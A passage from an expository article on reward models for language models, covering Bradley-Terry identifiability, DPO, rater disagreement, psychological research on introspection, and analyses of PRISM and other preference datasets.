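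The speed of this convergence depends heavily on d, the number of entries in the vector. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons and k is larger when the true score is smoother and lopsided pairs are rarer. With k = 4 and ten entries, ten times as much data roughly halves the bound. With 4,096 entries, it reduces the bound by about 0.2%. Real reward models may do much better than the bound, particularly if human preferences depend on only a few directions in the vector, a structure the theorem doesn't assume.

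The second assumption matters most for the residual term. It rules out any part of u that the fixed vector does not capture, so two responses with the same vector must have the same true score, however raters feel about them. The theorem also concerns only the total score, so a model could satisfy it perfectly without showing how much of a score comes from length.

For the paper, Sun and colleagues did over 12,000 training runs on fixed vectors from six language models, using two datasets from the AI company Anthropic. They judged each reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether a response wins from that response alone, generally beat the Bradley-Terry version, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. All the labels came from existing "golden" reward models, with simulated errors added.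 Since a golden model computes its score from the text, the experiments can't show how much of a human residual the text predicts.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. That is enough for choosing the best of 500 responses, but the penalised training described at the start also depends on the size of the score gaps, which determines how far the policy moves. An analyst also needs more than the order, because stretching the scale unevenly changes both the attribute weights and the residuals while leaving the order the same.

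### What the comparisons leave open

Choices depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. A feature that has the same value in both responses, such as the prompt's topic, cancels out of h(chosen) − h(rejected), so the comparison provides no information about that feature's readout weight.

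The undetermined constant doesn't affect a policy trained with the formula given earlier, because the policy only divides probability among responses to the same prompt. But it can easily mislead an analyst. If the analyst scores one response to each of 1,000 prompts and fits those scores to length, the 1,000 arbitrary constants go into the residual and make it look large. If poetry prompts happen to have high constants and short responses, the weight on length will be wrong as well. The analyst can avoid both errors by giving each prompt its own intercept, or by using only score differences between responses to the same prompt.

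Comparisons across prompts would determine the constants. These comparisons also produced better reward models in Sun and colleagues' experiments, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. A golden reward model can always rank two unrelated responses, but it is less clear whether people can consistently judge if a goldfish poem is better than a tax answer.

The comparisons also leave open how to divide the readout. Suppose each named attribute is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so that a = A·h for some table of numbers A. Then for any attribute weights b,

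w·h = b·(A·h) + (w − Aᵀb)·h.

The first term is the attribute part and the second is the residual term. Their sum is the same for every b, so the split between them is ambiguous, as in the previous section, except that a set of weights now represents the residual instead of a list of separate values. Training does not resolve this ambiguity, but an analyst can by requiring orthogonality or sparsity.

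Looking inside the network doesn't automatically solve this. Because h is a sum of contributions from the network's layers, Nadaf breaks a reward score into parts that add up exactly. He then swaps one component's activity between the preferred and rejected response and measures how much the score changes. Over about 695 pairs per model, the rank correlation between a component's share of the score and its measured effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Other parts of the network may compensate when one part changes. An exact breakdown of a score is thus a poor guide to what removing one part would do.

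### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It reverses the formula for the best policy to obtain the reward that a given policy π implies:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) explains that Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in each comparison. DPO can therefore put the first term into the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

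The per-prompt constant is still arbitrary, but the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 now sets its level. The residual directly affects the probabilities. In the goldfish example, the residual gap of 0.6 at β = 0.5 multiplies the ratio of the first poem's probability to the second's by 3.3 compared with before training. Just as scores can grow without limit, DPO can keep lowering the losing response's probability to widen the gap for a single comparison.

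The residual spreads differently in DPO, however, because the implied score is a sum over the tokens of the response. Razin and colleagues show that the effect of a comparison on a new response depends on which tokens the two share. Training on a comparison that the original response wins can even lower the score of a paraphrase. In the agreement experiment, DPO-style scores ranked the original responses perfectly but ranked about 98% of the paraphrased pairs in the wrong order. They were also less accurate than ordinary reward models on paraphrased and translated chat responses, though as good or better on mathematics and code after training on chat. A preference that DPO learns from a few responses is thus more likely to stay tied to their exact wording.

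### Near-identical responses

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a rater's random errors ε are independent across responses. This is implausible when two responses are nearly the same, because a rater who is unusually fond of one will be unusually fond of the other. The assumption leads to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available.

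*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the guesses have equal scores. Under IIA, a third of people would choose each one. In reality, half would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between the other two.

The same paper shows that this can reverse a reward model's ranking. Its experiment used short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4 to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions that led it to choose an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers scored the GPT-4 answers higher. When trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher, and its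 accuracy on test pairs fell below 50%.

When people choose between one informative answer and the short answer, 70% pick the informative one, and the formula gives it a lead of 0.85. When they choose among three informative answers and the short one, the informative answers split the 70%, getting about 23% each, while the short answer keeps its 30%. The formula then gives the short answer a lead of 0.25 over each informative answer, so an analyst would see a preference for brevity that came entirely from the set of answers offered.

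Xu and colleagues find that the flaw is "not pronounced" in ordinary pairwise training, but it can still distort the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose a typo lowers a poem's score by 0.2 points, so that it wins 45% of its comparisons with unrelated poems that are otherwise equally good. If raters instead see the poem next to an identical copy without the typo, their feelings about the closing image apply to both versions and cancel out. Perhaps 95% will choose the clean copy, which the formula converts into a gap of 2.9, nearly fifteen times the real difference. Many pairs in preference data come from the same language model answering the same prompt, so milder forms of this distortion are probably common.

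Pairwise comparisons can't reveal how strongly the errors for two responses are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the independent errors with normally distributed ones that may be correlated, and proves that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise choice probabilities. In the pet example, each pair of guesses splits 50–50 whether or not "cat" and "feline" appeal to the same people. Asking people for the best of three distinguishes the two cases, and the paper proves that such choices are enough to identify both the average scores and the correlations, up to shifting and rescaling the scores. This result applies to a fixed set of options, so for responses that appear only once, a developer would still have to predict the correlations from the text.

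### Raters who disagree

Pooling raters with different tastes can create residuals that no individual rater has. For example, one prompt might have three responses, with the second 100 words longer than the first and the third 400 words longer than the first. Half the raters gain 2 points of satisfaction for every extra 100 words, and the other half lose 1 point. Length fully explains each rater's scores, so every individual residual is zero.

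In the pooled data, the middle response beats the shortest 57% of the time, the longest beats the middle one 52% of the time, and the longest beats the shortest 51% of the time. No set of three scores reproduces these percentages. If all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives scores of about −0.11, 0.07 and 0.04 from shortest to longest. The middle response scores highest, although the average rater's satisfaction rises with length. A least-squares line through these scores gives length a weight of 0.03 instead of the true average of 0.5, and leaves residuals of −0.07, 0.09 and −0.02. The middle response has no special quality, though an analyst might look for one to explain its residual.

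Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of different Bradley-Terry raters generally can't be written as one Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that, with unlimited data, DPO orders responses by Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset. They note that similar conclusions apply to reward models. The order therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also reanalysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a moderate change in the mix of alternatives put a different answer first.

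*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. The paper notes that usually at most one person labels each comparison, so the recorded preference for a pair is either 0% or 100%. It shows that with such data, a response that beats every other in the recorded comparisons will get the highest reward score, even if the remaining preferences form a cycle. But each recorded preference is then one person's choice, and a different rater might have reversed it. The result also covers only which response scores highest, while the division between attributes and residual depends on the gaps between scores.

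Anonymous data can't fix this because, according to Shirali and colleagues, no method can recover the average reward across raters without some information about who made which choice. They derive an approximate correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison from the same rater for each one in the data. In the length example, suppose each rater judges two separate pairs in which one response is a hundred words longer. If all raters shared the pooled preference, 51% would choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times. With the two opposed groups, 70% would do so.

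## What raters can and cannot say about their choices

A developer can't tell from choice data alone how much of a reward score comes from named attributes and how much from the residual term, so they might ask raters why they preferred one response. The HelpSteer2 raters wrote down such reasons. The usefulness of these reasons depends on how well people know the causes of their own judgements, which psychologists have tested since the 1970s.

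### Reports about the causes of a judgement

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked about it. If HelpSteer2 raters favoured whichever response they read last, they probably wouldn't say so in their written justifications either.

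According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgement by picking a plausible cause, based on general beliefs about what affects such judgements, rather than by observing the actual cause. For example, someone choosing stockings would find a fine knit a plausible reason for the choice, but not the stockings' position on the table. Explanations will therefore tend to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

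In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

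People also attribute their reactions to things that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and others without it. The description changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but 86% of those who read it said it increased the impact.

A third kind of error affects any dataset in which raters score the attributes. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students insisted that the traits had made them dislike him, when the dislike had come first. Similarly, a rater who dislikes a response for an unstated reason may mark it down for accuracy and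 then cite accuracy as the reason. An analyst who uses such accuracy scores as a named attribute will count part of the residual in the attribute part.

Nisbett and Bellows ran the most systematic test. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor, in versions that varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during the interview. They judged her on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed the same influences from one-line descriptions. The table gives the correlations:

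| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where the culture has clear rules about what should count, but observers were too (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Developers could apply this standard to written justifications by asking other people to guess the raters' reasons.

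The study is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest. Each correlation covers only five facts, so a value of 0.11 is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so the study could measure only average effects. If the coffee incident made some readers like the applicant more and others less, the average effect could have been zero even if every reader reported their own reaction correctly.

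Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge looking for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately. A reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), calls their review of earlier research selective. It argues that their data may reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead people to give the answers they think are expected.

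Even Nisbett and Wilson's own review contains evidence that people have some insight into their judgements. It cites a survey by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to each piece of information. Researchers compared these stated weights with weights estimated from the experts' actual judgements, and found serious discrepancies but almost always some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the correspondence to training, since experts can recite the rules they learned. By the same reasoning, raters should be most accurate about the criteria in their guidelines, which an analyst is also most likely to have listed already, and least accurate about whatever is left in the residual.

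### Explaining a choice that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

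Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding those they mentioned in later interviews brought the total to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but still no more than 27% on the spot, even when the faces were dissimilar.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone now looking at a solemn face praised the smile of the woman they had picked. Judges rated all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference between the two groups. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the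 interviews ruled out participants having noticed the swap but being afraid to say so.

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. For preference data, the results suggest that a rater's detailed and confident justification may not describe what caused the choice. Participants gave their explanations while looking at the face they had rejected, so the results don't show that their original choices lacked reasons they could state. Written responses may also be easier to tell apart than faces, since a rater can reread them. A developer could test this by showing raters some responses they had rejected, labelled as their choices, and counting how many they defend.

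### Cues and the qualities people infer from them

An accurate explanation can also leave out what an analyst wants to know. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the lens model of judgement, and Hammond applied it to clinical judgement in 1955. In this model, people infer a quality such as informativeness from cues because they can't observe it directly, and they may not notice which cues they used.

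Suppose every extra hundred words raises a reader's impression of informativeness by 0.3 units, and she gives 2 rating points for each unit of perceived informativeness. An analyst will find that a hundred extra words add 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points to her rating. The reader will say that she preferred the more informative answer, and may sincerely deny that length mattered. The analyst's weight is for length, a cue that produced the perception of informativeness she reports.

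*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the lens model to compare what people say they want from AI with what they reward. The data come from PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. Participants first rated how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. The comparison uses seven of these attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the participant's values. In each conversation, up to four language models then answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

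Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response. Seven were text measures meant to match the attributes in the survey. For safety, for example, they counted cautionary phrases. The other five, including length and refusal language, were properties the survey had not asked about. They used a regression to estimate each feature's association with ratings among responses to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen.

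Length had the largest weight, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with 5.56 more rating points. Relevance to the prompt came next at 3.69, followed by refusal language at −2.14 and lists and headings at 1.93. Cautionary phrases had almost no effect (0.05). The model that wrote the response and the position where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

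### Priorities, requests and reasons in PRISM

Raters' stated priorities did not reliably predict how much weight they gave to the matching text measures. If people know what they value, those who rank factuality high should give more weight to a measure of factuality. Averaged across the seven attributes, ranking an attribute one standard deviation higher was associated with only 0.09 more rating points per standard deviation of the matching text measure. The standard error was 0.08, so the true figure could easily be zero.

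This apparent lack of self-knowledge may partly reflect the text measures, most of which were poor. The factuality measure, which counted numbers and capitalised words, had an association of only 0.01 with how factual participants thought a response was. For length, the association was 0.09.

Chen and colleagues therefore used other participants' judgments to measure how strong each of the 21 models was on each attribute. They built these profiles from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. With this measure, stated priorities did predict ratings, with an average coefficient of 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who cared most about factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual.

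Part of this could reflect a general impression that some models are better at everything, since the seven profiles were strongly correlated. But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average coefficient was −0.06. When they removed each model's overall quality from its profiles, the association fell to 0.29. The profiles also have an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge, because averaging over many people removes noise found in a measure of one response. A combination of all twelve text features, weighted to predict participants' perceptions, gave an intermediate coefficient of 0.42.

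Participants could also leave written comments, and some brought up length without being asked. Text-matching rules identified 24% of participants as having asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% as having asked for shorter ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in such requests. The association also held with only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on comments written after the ratings. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give length roughly no weight. Participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

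The rules probably understate what people can say. A human coder checked a sample of comments and agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules had found. But the rules had missed around four fifths of all requests, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples.

Participants also rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their preferred response. These reasons closely followed how well they thought the response did on the same attribute (standardised association 0.55), but had almost no association with the matching text measure (0.03) or with length (0.05), as the lens model predicts. However, participants gave their reasons and perceptions together at the end of the conversation. Chen and colleagues note that people may have reconstructed both to fit a choice already made, which the teacher experiment shows can easily happen.

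All these results are observational. Longer answers may contain more useful material, so the weight on length may not reflect a taste for length itself. The models date from late 2023 and had instructions to stay under 50 words, so the result can't be extrapolated to thousand-word essays from current models. The participants were crowdworkers in short sessions, and nobody independently checked how factual or safe the responses were. Chen and colleagues planned the test of text measures before estimating any results, but added the comparison between measures and the analysis of written requests afterwards.

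### Unasked questions and poor measurements

The PRISM results show that a preference can look tacit just because nobody asked raters about it. Some raters explicitly asked for shorter answers, and their ratings matched their requests. But the survey didn't ask about length, so an analyst who worked only from the survey would have put the effect of length in the residual term and might have concluded that raters couldn't explain it.

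Poor measurement can also leave a large residual. Suppose raters care about factuality and say so, and the analyst lists it as an attribute, but the analyst's measure has a correlation of only 0.3 with real factuality. A least-squares fit on that measure can capture only 0.3² = 9% of the variation that factuality causes in the scores. The other 91% goes into the residual unless other attributes on the list happen to account for it. When the residual is large, it may therefore make sense to improve the measure of a familiar attribute before looking for a new one.

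Neither problem rules out tacit preferences. A minority of participants wrote about length, and most of the participants who rewarded length may not have known they did. To show that a preference is tacit, a researcher would have to ask about the right property, measure it well, and still find that people's answers didn't match their choices.

### Learning individual tastes without words

Another way to look for tacit preferences is to learn each person's taste from their choices and see how much this adds to what they can say. The PRISM ratings suggest that tastes differ from person to person. In Chen and colleagues' model, the typical weight on length is 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings, and individual weights vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

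These individual weights are very hard to estimate. The median participant had six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02 with those from the other half. Correlations were similarly low in simulations where people's weights differed by the estimated amount. A model with no personal information predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher with 65.8% accuracy. The most helpful personal information, including participants' written comments, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without any personal information raised it by 1.11.

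Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on the people themselves. Two years after the original study, they brought back 530 participants from 52 countries to talk with four AI models without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after DPO training on all participants' PRISM ratings;
- a version that also learned a set of numbers for each participant, which could capture tastes the participant had never put into words;
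- a Llama model with no PRISM training that received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the individually tuned model was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. So most of the gain came from tastes that participants shared. Kirk and colleagues also tried written descriptions of each person. Adding a summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings to a list of demographic facts made very little difference.

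These results don't show that choices contain far more information than words, because the models with written descriptions had no PRISM training and so had not learned the shared tastes or the personal ones. The comparison between the two fine-tuned models is fairer because they had the same starting point and the same ratings. It suggests that unspoken individual tastes are either small or too hard to learn from a few conversations, and Chen and colleagues' simulations make the second explanation credible.

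Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using that participant's profile from the original study. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones, but on individual judgements they agreed with the real participants much less than the participants agreed with themselves. A written profile seems to leave out much of what determines a particular choice, though GPT-4o's limited ability to imitate people could also explain the gap.

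Tacit preferences seem more likely to appear in fiction. Chen and colleagues describe *LiteraryTaste*, a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues, in which 60 readers stated their reading preferences and then each chose one text from each of 100 pairs of creative texts. The stated preferences were of limited use in modelling the choices. Without good measures of the qualities readers named, though, this could reflect the same measurement problem as in PRISM.

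### Asking which features mattered

If part of the residual consists of reasons that raters were never asked to give, developers can collect those reasons along with each choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking raters two additional questions. For the first, raters say which option is better on each feature, so a rater comparing two mushrooms might prefer the colour of one and the smell of the other. For the second, they describe which features mattered for their overall choice.

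The answers to the first question enter training through a second loss, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each feature separately. The method uses the answers to the second question to generate extra comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers mushroom (0, 1) to mushroom (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, which might be poison content. The method assumes that the second feature is irrelevant and swaps its values between the mushrooms to create a new comparison, in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1).

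If there are six features and the rater mentions one, the other five can be swapped in any combination, so a single answer can yield up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons. If the rater mentions three, it can yield up to seven. The method should therefore help most when few features matter, and Peng and colleagues found this in simulations. Reward models trained with both questions became accurate after fewer comparisons than those trained on choices alone. The method also worked better than choices alone on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

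Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each of three question formats, to answer 30 mushroom questions each. The format with both additional questions again produced the most accurate reward models. People who answered only the feature-by-feature question took longer than those who just chose a mushroom, and found the task more frustrating. Those who answered both did not take significantly longer or find it significantly more frustrating. This may be chance, since they had more to do than the feature-by-feature group, and 12 people per group is too few to show that the extra questions add no time or frustration.

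Peng and colleagues gave participants a formula for the tastiness of each mushroom and trained them to apply it instead of their own tastes, so they knew exactly which features mattered. Like the stockbrokers in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review, they could recite a rule they had learned. The experiment shows that people can pass on reasons they know, but it doesn't test whether they know why they like a poem.

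When people don't know all their reasons, the second question can do harm. A rater who unknowingly prefers long answers will not mention length, so the method will add comparisons in which the shorter answer wins. This trains the reward model to ignore length, which helps if the preference was a bias, but if the rater was responding to a real merit she couldn't name, the method will remove that merit from the score. Peng and colleagues add that it may be hard to swap a feature such as toxicity between two texts without changing anything else.

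They also recognise that some preferences may not divide into features. Their example is someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce. Questions about features can't reveal such a preference, and a reward model that adds up feature scores can represent it only if "being a football" is one of the features.

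## How much of human preference named attributes account for

Developers can also estimate the size of the residual term without asking raters for reasons, by predicting the same choices twice, once from named attributes alone and once with an ordinary reward model that can use anything in the text. If the reward model predicts better, it has learned something the named attributes don't capture.

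The usual measure of prediction is the AUC (area under the curve). Take one comparison that the left-hand response won and another that the right-hand response won. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the left-hand response a better chance in the comparison it won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The named attributes' share of the predictable signal is then

share = (AUC of named attributes − 0.5) / (AUC of reward model − 0.5).

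With AUCs of 0.6 and 0.7, the share is one half.

Even a perfect reward model has an AUC below 1, because raters' choices are partly random. If the better response scores 1 point higher in every pair, as in the goldfish example, raters choose it 73% of the time, and a model that outputs the true scores has an AUC of 0.73. The gap between a reward model's AUC and 1 therefore includes random error, disagreement among raters and any signal that both predictions miss.

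The AUC also depends only on the order of a model's predictions. Suppose the attribute part contributes 0.4 of that 1-point lead in every pair and the residual contributes 0.6. The attributes alone give the leading response a 60% chance of being preferred instead of 73%, but they favour the same response every time, so their AUC is also 0.73 and their share is 100%. The share therefore misses any part of the residual that rises and falls with the named attributes, so it overstates their contribution, as the orthogonal split does.

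### Finding attributes in the data

Early studies of this kind chose their attributes in advance, so researchers couldn't use them to find attributes they hadn't thought to include. Sharma and colleagues (2023), for example, regressed human choices on named features to look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the attributes from the data. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector with a few active features out of many. An embedding model first turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers. For each pair, the researchers subtract one vector from the other, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the difference from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that the first response has more of some property, and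 a negative value means that the second has more. This step doesn't use the raters' choices, so it finds differences between responses whether or not they affect raters' preferences.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses, for instance "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The analysis keeps a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 when principal components, a standard way to summarise vectors, replaced the autoencoder.

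The last step estimates how each feature relates to raters' choices:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ).

Here z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from appearing to explain preferences just because it is common in long answers.

### Results on chat data

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They report AUCs for five of them, using a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the unrestricted reward model:

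| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features have an AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The five shares average 67%.

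The middle column comes from a regression on all 1,536 numbers in the embedding. The 32 features keep an average of 84% of that regression's gain over chance, so compressing the embedding into them loses fairly little. About two thirds of the average gap between the features and the reward model exists before the compression, because the embedding lacks some information or a simple regression can't extract it.

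HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, has by far the largest gap, probably in part because the features describe the responses without the prompt and so can't capture whether an answer suits the question. Letting the regression combine prompt and response raised the embedding's AUC on this dataset from 0.647 to 0.674. Whether an answer suits the question is an attribute that can be named, so some of the unexplained signal in HH-RLHF probably comes from attributes that can be named.

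The 67% is also not a share of variance. If score gaps and raters' errors follow normal distributions, the AUC of a prediction that has correlation ρ with the rater's perceived gap, errors included, is

AUC = 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(ρ/√2).

An AUC of 0.672 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.38, and 0.766 to 0.57. Squaring these gives 14% and 33% of the variance, so the features account for only about 43% as much variance as the reward model. The conversion is rough, especially because the AUCs are averages over five datasets, but it shows how much the choice of scale matters.

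Even these figures may overstate how much the descriptions explain, because the regression uses the features' numerical values and not their descriptions. The correlation between a feature's values and the marks based on its description averaged only 0.33. Someone who applied the 32 descriptions by hand would probably predict choices less well than the features do.

### What the features describe

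Some features matched well-known preferences. In Community Alignment, direct and relevant answers won 36 percentage points more often, and answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points won 48 points less often. On LMArena, answers with Markdown formatting won 19 points more often.

Other features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect in PRISM of the features compared across datasets. A developer who mixes these datasets and gives each attribute a single weight will leave the differences between groups in the residual.

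Raters' written explanations provide a partial check on the features. A language model compared 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with four features active in each pair. It found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The remaining 39.6% include reasons that the features did not capture. For example, one rater chose a plot outline because it was the most structured, but the most active feature was about time management.

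The matching rule was lenient, however. A rater's explanation counted as a match if it mentioned the feature's subject, even if the rater liked something that the feature's description said was missing. Active features also describe how the two responses differ, and a rater asked to justify a choice is likely to mention visible differences, whether or not they caused the choice. The match rate is therefore good evidence that the features describe the responses in terms people use, but weaker evidence that they explain the choices.

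Tastes also differed within a single dataset, Community Alignment, whose raters disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. Raters strongly preferred lists on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. Learning each rater's weight on this one feature from 16 conversations raised the AUC by up to 1.1 percentage points.

### Relabelling a thousand comparisons

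The largest effect on LMArena was a preference against refusals, which won 31 percentage points less often. In the comparisons where this feature was strongest, one response refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded winner in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original reward model had learned to score unsafe answers higher. The change in accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics, was within the margin of error.

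The same relabelling changed the LMArena rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. (On this scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.)

This experiment shows that a describable feature of the data had a large effect on what the reward model learned. It doesn't show why people voted as they did. Some may have wanted the toxic content, while others may have been testing the chatbots' limits or resented being lectured. The preference also wasn't necessarily tacit, since a voter could easily have given "it refused to answer" as a reason.

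### Creative work and its audiences

Named attributes might account for less of human preference where taste matters more than usefulness. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from fiction, humour, journalism, academia, law, mathematics and programming. Its 42 prediction tasks use decisions that people had already made, such as upvoting a story, accepting a paper or merging a code change, rather than comparisons requested from raters.

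They divide preference into four parts:

preference = verifiable + articulable + tacit + noise and personal taste.

A program can check the verifiable part, such as whether a code change passes its tests. The articulable part covers criteria that a language model can score from a written description, such as whether a story has good rhythm when read aloud. The tacit part is the remaining shared preference.

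Spangher and colleagues estimate how much of human decisions programs and written criteria leave unexplained. For each task, one model predicts the decisions from programs alone, and another from programs and written criteria. The full model is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that learns from the text itself, with the criterion scores added where they help. The "articulability gap" is the full model's AUC minus the AUC of the model that uses programs and criteria. The researchers say they have not shown that this gap is tacit knowledge.

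The subtraction is only meaningful if the criteria are nearly as good as they can be and the full model isn't exploiting irrelevant clues. To find criteria, the researchers used four automated methods, most of which show a language model examples and ask what distinguishes the successful texts. They then estimated how much the undiscovered criteria might add:

possible further gain = G · μ/(1 − μ).

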